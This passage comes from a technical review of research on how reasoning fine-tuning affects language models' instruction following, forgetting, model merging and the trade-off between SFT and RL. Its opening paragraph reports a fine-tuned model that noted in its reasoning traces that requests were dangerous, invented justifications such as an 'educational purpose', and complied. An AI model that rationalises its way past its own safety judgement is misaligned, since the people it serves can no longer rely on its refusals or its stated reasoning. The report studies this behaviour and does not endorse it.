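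The trained model often wrote in its traces that a request was dangerous, then gave a justification, such as an educational purpose, and answered. A search for such phrases flagged 67.3% of responses after training with traces, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Across checkpoints, this rate rose and fell almost exactly with the rate of compliance, but the correlation doesn't prove causation. A phrase search can also miss cases or flag responses wrongly. Base models have had little or no training in refusal. Ren and colleagues did not test whether a later stage with safety examples, such as Tencent's second stage, would repair the damage.

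### The earlier results

Much of the case that reasoning SFT damages other abilities rests on Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained the same Qwen3-14B base model on 47,000 mathematics problems for 1.5 epochs, using traces from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. SFT lowered the model's IFEval score from 69.2 to 42.3, while RL on the same problems left it at 70.0 with similar gains in mathematics. They concluded that gains from RL transfer to other tasks, while SFT tends to make the model forget other tasks.

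Ren and colleagues argue that the run by Huan and colleagues stopped too early. Their own single pass gave a milder version of the same result, with IFEval down ten points. But short training probably doesn't account for the whole loss. With batches of 512, Huan and colleagues' run made about 138 updates, and at 160 updates Ren and colleagues' model was within three points of its starting score. Huan and colleagues also trained on answers without traces and got an IFEval score of 41.4, whereas Ren and colleagues saw at most a negligible dip with that kind of data.

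Differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Huan and colleagues' trained models scored 2.3% and 3.3% on a test of spotting false statements, far below what guessing would give if each question has two possible answers, which suggests that they seldom produced an answer the grader could read. For that test and IFEval, Huan and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, whereas Ren and colleagues sampled. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided always taking the most probable token in *Through the Valley* because it often makes reasoning models repeat themselves.

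Their comparison with RL is less useful because their RL set-up was probably poor. After 640 updates on the same problems, their RL model scored only 19.7 on AIME, against 55.7 for the one trained by Huan and colleagues. Ren and colleagues also warn against reading the comparison as a general ranking.

Luo and colleagues had already found a fall and recovery, but theirs depended on the number of training examples. They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. With 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-14B's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original score. Scores recovered with more traces, and the 14B model reached 66% with 32,000, but two of the smallest models were still below their starting scores with all 220,000.

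Luo and colleagues measured their low point at the end of a complete run. They increased the batch size along with the amount of data, so if the listed batch sizes are totals, every run made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, far more than the 20 to 40 after which Ren and colleagues' models began to recover. Long training on too few traces can evidently leave a model's abilities reduced, at least when the model is small.

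Ren and colleagues traced the damage to the models imitating the style of the reasoning traces. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of responses in which the model stopped to reconsider rose from under 5% to about 75%, and those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer. To check whether length itself was harmful, they tested the models on chains of simple arithmetic. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 30% as its responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake.

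The damage also carried over into RL. Luo and colleagues ran RL on three small models, and the versions first trained on 8,000 reasoning traces stayed behind versions with no reasoning SFT. The versions first trained on 128,000 traces learned faster and finished higher. Even the 0.5B model, which SFT had made worse, ended 13% above its original score.

### Starting from a base model

Ren and colleagues deliberately chose base models to separate newly learned abilities from the preservation of old ones. This limits how far their results apply to staged recipes. In a recipe like Motif's, the reasoning stage follows a stage of general instructions, so the model has a high instruction-following score to lose. A base model that scores 64 on IFEval has much less to lose, and its return to 64, or to 69, doesn't show that a model at 90 would return to 90.

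Huan and colleagues' survey of published models gives a less encouraging hint. They computed a transferability index, the average relative change on tests that need little reasoning divided by the average relative change on mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

All nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index, and seven of them had started from instruction-tuned models. But the index exaggerates losses when the gain in mathematics is small. In their own experiment, the model trained without traces lost an average of 45% on these tests and had an index of −250, while the one trained with traces lost 65% and had an index of −41. The published models also differ in data, size and length of training, and IFEval is only one of the four tests behind the index.

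Li, Zhan and colleagues start from a post-trained model and report that this is more efficient than teaching the same reasoning to a base model. To limit the damage, they sort the examples in every epoch from least to most familiar, judged by the starting model's average loss on each. Their recovery rule concerns the model's overall ability, not instruction following in particular. Luo and colleagues also began with instruction-tuned models but tested only mathematics. RedStar's experiments with increasing amounts of reasoning data come closer to the missing test.

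## RedStar and later tests: does reasoning training weaken instruction following?

*RedStar* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on long mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model. Because the Qwen2.5 models already followed instructions, this training could weaken that ability. The team, mainly from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and Peking University, varied the number of traces from zero to a million and also tested skills that the traces did not cover.

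### More traces, weaker general skills

The 7-billion-parameter model's score on HelloBench, which tests long-form writing such as summaries and open-ended answers, fell from 83.23 with no reasoning data to 37.60 with a million samples. Its score on SedarEval, a set of 1,000 questions that each have their own marking rubric, fell from 57.55 to 26.04. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 31.0 to 41.7 over the same range.

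The 14-billion-parameter model's general scores declined steadily rather than collapsing. Training it for so long also brought little benefit, since the first 4,000 samples raised its mathematics average from 35.8 to 44.3 and the other 996,000 added 1.1 points.

Xu and colleagues suspect that so much reasoning data turns a small model into a specialist that forgets everything else. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites several other studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long traces. The comparison within each model size is fairly well controlled because the starting weights and tests stay the same. But more samples probably also meant more weight updates, and the 4,000-sample set has only the hardest problems, while the full set includes much easier ones. No run mixed in general data, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing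 so would have prevented the losses.

The IFEval scores come from larger models.

| Model | IFEval, prompt-level strict | How it relates to RedStar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.2 | Starting model |
| RedStar, 32B | 55.5 | The same model after about 20,000 traces (4,000 mathematics, 16,000 code) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 41.4 | Teacher that wrote the traces |

RedStar was trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so their scores can be compared directly as before and after training. RedStar scored 24.7 points lower, a loss of about 134 prompts. Alibaba trained QwQ, RedStar's teacher, separately, so QwQ's score is not a controlled comparison, but it is still informative because RedStar scored between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ. Another Qwen2.5 32B model, trained on DeepSeek's samples, which included general data, scored only seven points below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

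Part of RedStar's drop on IFEval may come from the scoring. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the reasoning before running IFEval's checks, and a response would nearly always break a rule such as "no commas" or "fewer than 100 words" if its reasoning counted. On HelloBench, RedStar's responses averaged 2,374 words, compared with 1,023 for the starting model. On SedarEval's complex-instruction questions, which are graded with rubrics, its score rose from 73.1 to 78.0.

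The team concludes that training on long traces does not hinder general performance. They base this on an average over six groups of tests, which rose from 68.1 to 68.8 for the 32B model. The tests did not include IFEval.

### Two causes of one drop

Fine-tuning may change the weights so that a model follows instructions less well however it answers. Call this the training effect. Alternatively, the model may still have the skill but lose track of the request while it writes thousands of tokens before the answer. Call this the answering effect. Let $S(\theta, m)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$ that answers in mode $m$, either directly or after a trace. With $\theta_0$ for the weights before reasoning training and $\theta_1$ for the weights after it,

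$$\underbrace{S(\theta_1, \text{trace}) - S(\theta_0, \text{direct})}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{S(\theta_1, \text{direct}) - S(\theta_0, \text{direct})}_{\text{training effect}} + \underbrace{S(\theta_1, \text{trace}) - S(\theta_1, \text{direct})}_{\text{answering effect}}$$

Xu and colleagues measured only the total drop, 24.7 points, and did not test RedStar with the trace switched off. If it scored 75 that way, the training effect would be about 5 points and the answering effect about 20. If it scored 57, the effects would be about 23 and 2 points.

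In a staged recipe, replay or a later general stage can repair damage to the weights. But if the reasoning trace itself interferes with instruction following, a developer might do better to turn off reasoning for simple requests.

### The same weights with and without a trace

To isolate the effect of reasoning before answering, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt. They ran each model twice on IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine several constraints, once with direct answers and once with a request to reason step by step first. They report that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when told to reason, but their results table lists 13 models, of which 12 did worse. Every model did worse on ComplexBench.

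The table gives instruction-level loose IFEval scores for six of the models. The last column gives scores when a separately trained classifier decided for each prompt whether the model should reason.

| Model | Direct answer | Told to reason | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
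| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 90.4 |

The classifier recovered much of the loss, but for ten of the 13 models it still scored lower than never reasoning at all. (Its scores cover only half of the prompts, so small gaps mean little.)

Most of these models are ordinary assistants with little or no training on long reasoning traces, so the results may not apply to a model that has just gone through reasoning SFT. Asking a model to reason also adds an instruction, which could interfere with the others.

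Senthil Kumar's *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) avoided both problems by using models with a built-in thinking switch. Five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, answered the same IFEval prompts with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered their prompt-level strict scores by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family gained 1.5 to 3.3 points from thinking, and the fourth stayed level.

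The effects on particular kinds of instruction were larger than these small averages. Thinking helped with planning-like constraints, which require counting or an overall structure, and hurt with exact constraints, which depend on precise local form and can fail because of one stray comma. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 partly results from the choice of groups. The four Hunyuan models are a better test, and all of them showed the same split, gaining 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning-like constraints and losing 5.3 to 9.6 on the exact ones.

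Li, Yu and colleagues read individual responses and similarly found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use the letter q six times, but also led them to exceed word limits and add explanations that broke a rule.

Answer length accounts for much of the loss on exact constraints. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it probably understates the loss.

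Qwen3-32B's scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Senthil Kumar measured 76.2 with thinking off and 73.9 with it on. *DecIF* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists 84.8 and 84.3, and Alibaba's own report lists 83.2 and 85.0. Scores differ by up to 11 points across the three sources, but the gap between modes within each is about two points or less. The reasoning trace may lower scores more in a model that, unlike Qwen3, wasn't trained in both modes.

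Results for newer models are similarly mixed. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests exact character-level tasks, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one worked example. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered.

### Long traces and distant instructions

An instruction usually comes at the start of the prompt, so a longer reasoning trace puts more text between it and the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a required closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every constraint on 50.7% of the problems, a measure called hard accuracy.

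The three models that Fu and colleagues examined complied less with instructions as their reasoning traces grew longer. This is weak evidence on its own, because harder problems tend to produce longer traces and the models also complied least on hard problems. On IFEval, Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance.

Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the reasoning traces. Each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to finish reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Compliance fell steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight per problem. This tests the answering effect directly, but only on one small model and 90 easy problems.

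Next they added "Wait" and repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8 to 59.3 even though the trace was longer, so length alone can't be the problem. Either the distance from the instruction matters or a second reminder simply helps, and this test can't separate the two explanations. With the reminder, Qwen3-32B's share of correct answers also fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

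Attention scores, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier token, are consistent with the distance explanation. Li, Yu and colleagues found that models usually gave less attention to the constraint while writing an answer if they had reasoned first. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the decrease was larger on prompts where reasoning hurt than on those where it helped. This is only a correlation, so lower attention may be a symptom of worse instruction following rather than a cause.

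### Before and after reasoning training

To test the effect of training, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B, none longer than 8,192 tokens. Separately, they trained the same four models with RL and no SFT.

| Starting model | Hard accuracy before | After SFT | After RL only | Average mathematics score before | After SFT | After RL only |
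|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 23.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 29.1 | 32.6 |

All four models followed instructions less well after SFT. The general 7B model solved 34 fewer of the 420 problems, which cut its score by about half. The other three each solved six to nine fewer, and any one of these drops could be due to chance. These three also started with such low scores that they could not fall much further.

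Like RedStar, this experiment measures only the combined effect of the fine-tuning and the longer traces that the fine-tuned models write when they answer. It gives clearer evidence about which kind of reasoning training does more harm, since SFT lowered compliance more than RL in three of the four models. With a small added reward for putting the reasoning inside the required markers, the general 7B model scored 14.5 after RL, close to its starting score.

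The effect of training is easier to isolate when a model already writes traces before the extra training, because it then answers in broadly the same way afterward. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a 1.5B reasoning model with different length limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.1 to 19.1 and the mathematics average fell from 36.1 to 28.7. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy fell to 14.3 and the mathematics average rose to 39.8. The effects of training and of writing traces still overlap somewhat, because the limit also changes the length of the trained model's traces.

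None of these studies tested the same model before and after reasoning SFT with direct answers both times. Ren and colleagues' comparison comes closest, since their model's instruction following did not collapse when they deleted the traces from the training answers. But the model then also stopped writing traces, so it is unclear whether the collapse came from training on traces or from writing them before answering.

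### Instructions about the trace itself

Users may also want to control the reasoning, for instance to read it in their own language or to limit its cost. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Each question came with one of six instructions, such as writing only in French or without commas, applied to either the reasoning trace or the main response. On average, six open models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time in the response but only 15.6% of the time in the trace. None ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or in JSON format when asked.

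All six models complied less often in the trace on harder question sets. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78, though each correlation rests on only five question sets. When Kwon and colleagues told the models that their reasoning had broken the rule and let them try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45%.

Their other remedy was a small SFT run on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They collected 953 of the model's own responses and edited the traces, with either simple rules or GPT-4o, until nearly all the traces followed the instruction.

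| gpt-oss-20b | Traces that obey | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11% | 77% |
| After 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| After all 953 examples | 44% | 68% |

The model writes traces before and after this training, so the gain comes from the change in its weights. Ordinary reasoning data probably contains few traces written under any constraint, so a student has few examples to learn from. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a mismatch between the training questions and the test questions. Another possibility is that a model solves fewer problems when it has to think in fewer words or in JSON. Testing accuracy without any instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

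### Reasoning training that left instruction following intact

The strongest counter-evidence comes from reasoning data about instructions instead of mathematics. Hui and colleagues generated 30,000 instructions with explicit constraints and had Qwen3-32B answer them twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without. They trained three Qwen3 base models on each version of the data. LiveBench's instruction-following section is harder than IFEval, and Multi-IF tests three-turn conversations in several languages.

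| Student | IFEval strict, direct | IFEval strict, traces | LiveBench, direct | LiveBench, traces | Multi-IF third turn, direct | Multi-IF third turn, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 51.9 | 61.7 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 78.2 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 | 71.9 | 62.2 | 54.4 |

Out of 541 IFEval prompts, the models passed three more at 4B, two fewer at 8B and five fewer at 14B, small changes that Hui and colleagues describe as a drop. LiveBench scores rose by 4.5 to 9.8 points. The only clear losses came in later turns of conversations, which Hui and colleagues attribute to single-turn training data. Long traces therefore don't have to weaken instruction following if the training answers also satisfy constraints. But the students were base models that acquired the skill during this training, so the experiment doesn't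 show whether mathematics traces would later erase it.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is closer to that test, because its training started from a finished assistant. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts, mostly mathematics, code and safety, with reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. They saw no catastrophic forgetting after SFT, and most general benchmarks improved. After 90 steps of RL on mathematics, the model scored 22 points higher than Phi-4 on IFEval. Most of that gain probably came from SFT, since the RL run was short and covered only one subject.

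Phi-4 had room to improve, since Microsoft had called its IFEval result a "real weakness" in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). A low starting score doesn't fully explain the result, because the models that Fu and colleagues trained also started low and got worse. Their 18,000 traces were all mathematics, while Microsoft used far more data, more varied prompts and a different teacher. RedStar had about 20,000 traces and started from an assistant that was already good at IFEval. Given these differences, both reports could be right even though they disagree.

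Two studies from 2026 suggest that reasoning and instruction following can support each other when training targets both. In *ImpRIF*, SFT on reasoning about the constraints improved performance on complex instructions more than RL alone did, and SFT followed by RL worked best. *Rufus-Air*, an open post-training recipe, puts instruction-following RL after RL on reasoning and code. That stage raised IFEval by 4.0 points to 94.5, and instruction following improved more than when the same stage started directly from the SFT checkpoint. Because the stage used RL with explicit rewards for compliance, the result doesn't show whether a general SFT stage would have done as well.

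## Counting what a model forgets, question by question

Most of the experiments so far compare average scores before and after training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares answers question by question instead. It tests almost 30 combinations of model and training method, each against the checkpoint its training started from, and counts the answers that changed.

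### Lost answers and gained answers

Forgetting, in their terms, is the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Backward transfer is the share it got wrong before and right afterwards. Both are shares of all $N$ questions in a test, not of the questions the model first got right. With $a_i = 1$ for a correct answer to question $i$ and 0 for a wrong one,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0] \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1]$$

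Accuracy after training equals accuracy before, minus $F$, plus $BT$, so a change in the average score shows only the difference between $BT$ and $F$. A model that drops from 80% to 70% may have lost 10% of the answers and gained none, or lost 30% and gained 20%. During instruction tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B lost 8.0% of the answers and gained 8.9%, which an average would show as a rise of about one point. Harmon and colleagues argue that such losses matter because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, doesn't make up for forgetting another.

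### Subtracting lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some answers change by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Every $k-1$ wrong guesses then come with one right guess on average, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ owes $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of it to luck. To estimate the share of answers lost by chance, they multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate after it:

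$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})$$

The estimate for gains is the same number. They subtract it from both $F$ and $BT$ and set any negative result to zero.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test before training and 70% after, with 15% of the questions changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The estimated share of questions it guessed correctly before training is 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, the share of questions expected to change from right to wrong by luck alone. Subtracting 2 points from both changes leaves 13% forgotten and 3% gained. Excluding lucky guesses, the model's score before training was about 73.3%. That is the most it could have forgotten, and it forgot about 18% of it.

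This correction is probably too small. It applies the whole test's error rate to questions the model had only guessed, but a model that is still guessing gets three quarters of those wrong. Suppose the model in the example learned nothing and stopped knowing the answers to 13.3% of the questions. Guessing alone would then produce the raw figures above, 15% lost and 5% gained, yet the corrected figures would still show a 3% gain.

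To check the forgetting scores, Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times and made a stricter count from questions on which two runs agreed. The two measures correlated strongly, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What the models lost and gained

The main tests are 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, which the team split into nearly 100 parts and sorted into nine subject groups. Six sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers, including AIME and MATH-500, form one of the groups. Harmon and colleagues classify forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. The table gives corrected percentages for selected models.

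| Training | Model | Lost, all groups | Gained, all groups | Gained, free-form mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek's samples | 9.3 | 15.4 | 49.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek's samples | 6.0 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
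| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 | 32.2 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 38.7 |
| | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 37.5 |
| | OpenCodeReasoner 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| | OpenCodeReasoner 14B | 14.9 | 5.8 | 22.0 |

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models usually lost less. The losses were greatest in the culture and knowledge groups, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% and 20.6%. These labels are loose, since the culture group consists of one task about sports and one about film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes an object-counting task. The gains were largest in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues think the gains mostly reflect knowledge that the base model already had but needed a carefully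 written prompt to use.

Models trained for reasoning from a base model gained more and lost slightly less than models instruction-tuned from the same base. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which lost 21.4% and gained 6.7%. It often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

Reasoning training that starts from an assistant model most closely matches Motif's approach of adding a reasoning stage after a general one. With small datasets, the models forgot little, and nearly all of the large gains were in free-form mathematics. With large datasets, the results were mixed. The first OpenThinker model lost more answers than it gained, while its successor of the same size gained slightly more than it lost. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on programming, lost two to three times as much as they gained.

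Harmon and colleagues credit OpenThinker's better results to its broader data. When they grouped all the reasoning models by subject mix, those trained on one or two subjects forgot more, especially in subjects far from mathematics and code. But they conclude that no single factor explains the results from large datasets. The models also differ in size, teacher and amount of data.

Two models in this last group also seem to be in the wrong place, so neither is good evidence about what happens to an ordinary assistant. OpenMath2 lost 28.8%, the most of any model, but its listed starting scores are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Intellect-2 lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, but its starting scores nearly match those of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B.

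Some answers were counted as lost because the model gave them in the wrong format. When the options were numbers, the OpenCodeReasoner models answered with a number instead of the letter that the prompt asked for, and some answers appeared inside Python code. The team had another language model read the responses to catch such cases, which mainly corrected outliers and left the trends unchanged. Code-specialised base models also seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. A lost answer is therefore one that the model no longer gives under this test, and the reason may be a failure to follow the format. None of the benchmarks measures instruction following directly, so the study can't show how much of that skill models lose in a reasoning stage.

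### Merging with the starting checkpoint

Harmon and colleagues also tested whether merging a trained model with its starting checkpoint restores what it forgot. They averaged the weights in different proportions for three 7-billion-parameter models. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the merged models forgot 6% to 14% relative to the base model and 10% to 15% relative to the coding model. For OpenThinker3, they forgot 26% to 34% relative to the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gained about 2%. The forgetting amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of what the starting model had known. The merged OpenThinker3 models often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

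OpenThinker was the only partial success. With 80% of the weight on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the merged model lost 3.6% and gained 4.6% compared with that starting model. But compared with OpenThinker, it lost more mathematics answers than it gained.

The likely explanation is how far training had moved the weights. Harmon and colleagues measured the size of the change relative to the size of the starting weights:

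$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert}$$

Drift was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder and about 20% for OpenThinker3, but only 1.8% for OpenThinker and 0.6% for s1.1, which the team also found safe to merge. Four models are too few to set a threshold, but a developer can calculate drift before merging. A link between low drift and safe merging would also fit NVIDIA's experience with Nemotron Nano 2, where both parent models came from the same SFT model. Harmon and colleagues note that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more.

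### Does SFT forget more than RL?

The main results pool models trained with SFT and with RL. In an appendix, Harmon and colleagues separate them and see no systematic difference in forgetting. But the models differ in many other ways, which could hide a real difference.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, ran a controlled comparison and found a large difference. Most of their work uses models that read images, which they taught to solve jigsaw puzzles of nine pieces. They repeated the test on two text models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with competition-style mathematics as the new task. Each model went through RL and, separately, through SFT on three kinds of answers to the same problems:

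- the final answer alone
- a short explanation by GPT-4o, followed by the answer
- correct solutions written by the version of the model that had gone through RL

The table gives average scores for the 7B model. The new task is a held-out tenth of the training collection.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | New task | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
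| RL | 49.3 | 90.2 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| SFT, answers only | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT, GPT-4o explanations | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT, the RL model's solutions | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

SFT on GPT-4o's explanations lowered the IFEval score by 16 points, while RL barely lowered it. But SFT on the RL model's solutions matched RL on the old tasks and beat it on the new one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters more for forgetting than the algorithm. The finding held at all four learning rates they tried, from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

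Training on bare answers did by far the most damage. The model probably learned to answer without working through the problem, which would ruin its score on word problems even if it still knew the mathematics. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, deleted the reasoning traces but kept the worked solutions, and IFEval scores hardly fell.

The explanation Zhang and colleagues offer starts from how familiar a text is to the model. They measure this as perplexity, the exponential of the average SFT loss on the text, so a familiar text has low perplexity. The RL model's solutions were more familiar to the starting model than GPT-4o's explanations were. To show why this should protect old skills, they consider one small training step on an example $u$ and its effect on another example $v$:

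$$\Delta \log p(v) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(v)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves the product unchanged, so if training on $v$ makes $u$ more likely, training on $u$ makes $v$ more likely by the same amount. They reason that pretraining on old knowledge made the familiar solutions likely, so training on those solutions should do little harm to the old knowledge. The symmetry holds for a single small step. The rest of the argument is a plausible inference, because a text can be familiar for reasons unrelated to the skill a developer wants to keep.

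The two kinds of reasoning also differ in more than familiarity, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4o received the correct answer and wrote a sketch of at most 300 words to make it seem reasonable, whereas the RL model's solutions were its own successful attempts at the problems. The effect on IFEval varied by task. When the 3B model learned multiple-choice science instead, GPT-4o's explanations raised IFEval by 2.3 points but lowered GSM8K by 9.9.

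Other work supports the idea that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) both attribute RL's lower forgetting mainly to training on text the model itself generates. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to sequential SFT by replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks instead of the original training answers. With one 7-billion-parameter model, plain sequential SFT lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying 10% of the earlier data this way reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and replaying 1% reduced it to 2.3. Alibaba applied the same principle when it replayed reasoning data in Qwen3's fusion stage.

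### Learning rate, batch size and order

More recently, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) disputed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that SFT is to blame for forgetting. They repeated some of the experiments in which models had forgotten badly after SFT, but chose the learning rate and batch size using scores on both the old skills and the new task. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.0 point lower on the new task, tool use, but retained 9.3 points more on a set of old skills that includes IFEval.

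They also trained a model in two SFT stages, first on science questions and then on tool use. With the original settings, the model scored well on tool use, at 64.3%, but its science skill collapsed, which a developer checking only the new task would have missed. Changing only the second stage's settings let the model learn tool use while keeping its science and general scores.

This weakens the claim that training on answers the model didn't write must cause forgetting, and suggests that some reported losses come from poorly chosen settings. The result may not apply to long reasoning traces, since a lower learning rate did not prevent IFEval scores from falling in the short runs by Ren and colleagues.

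RL forgets too when researchers follow individual questions. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, track each question's success rate over many checkpoints and split the net gain into two parts:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}$$

For each question, attained gain is the rise from the starting score to the best score so far, and unrecovered loss is the fall from that best score to the current one. Both are then averaged over questions. These measures also capture skills that a model gained and then lost during training, which the before-and-after count by Harmon and colleagues misses.

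One of their experiments tests how the order of examples affects SFT. They saved the successful solutions from an RL run and trained new copies of the starting model on them with the same settings, once in the order RL had produced them and once shuffled. In all six combinations of model and subject, the original order gave a higher attained gain but also a higher unrecovered loss. In four of the six, the shuffled run had the higher final average score. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, shuffling reduced unrecovered loss from 12.4 points to 4.3 and raised the final score from 53.2 to 57.0.

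Replaying earlier solutions during the ordered run lowered the unrecovered loss in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, but the final average score rose in three cases and fell in the other three. The data changed gradually in these runs, whereas the subject changes sharply between two SFT stages.

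## What public reports say about their stages, and what they omit

Most developers publish a finished model's scores and a short account of how they trained it. Two teams published more in September and October 2026. Amazon published scores for every checkpoint in its pipeline, and the Indian company Gnani.AI described the training runs that led to its model, including one it discarded.

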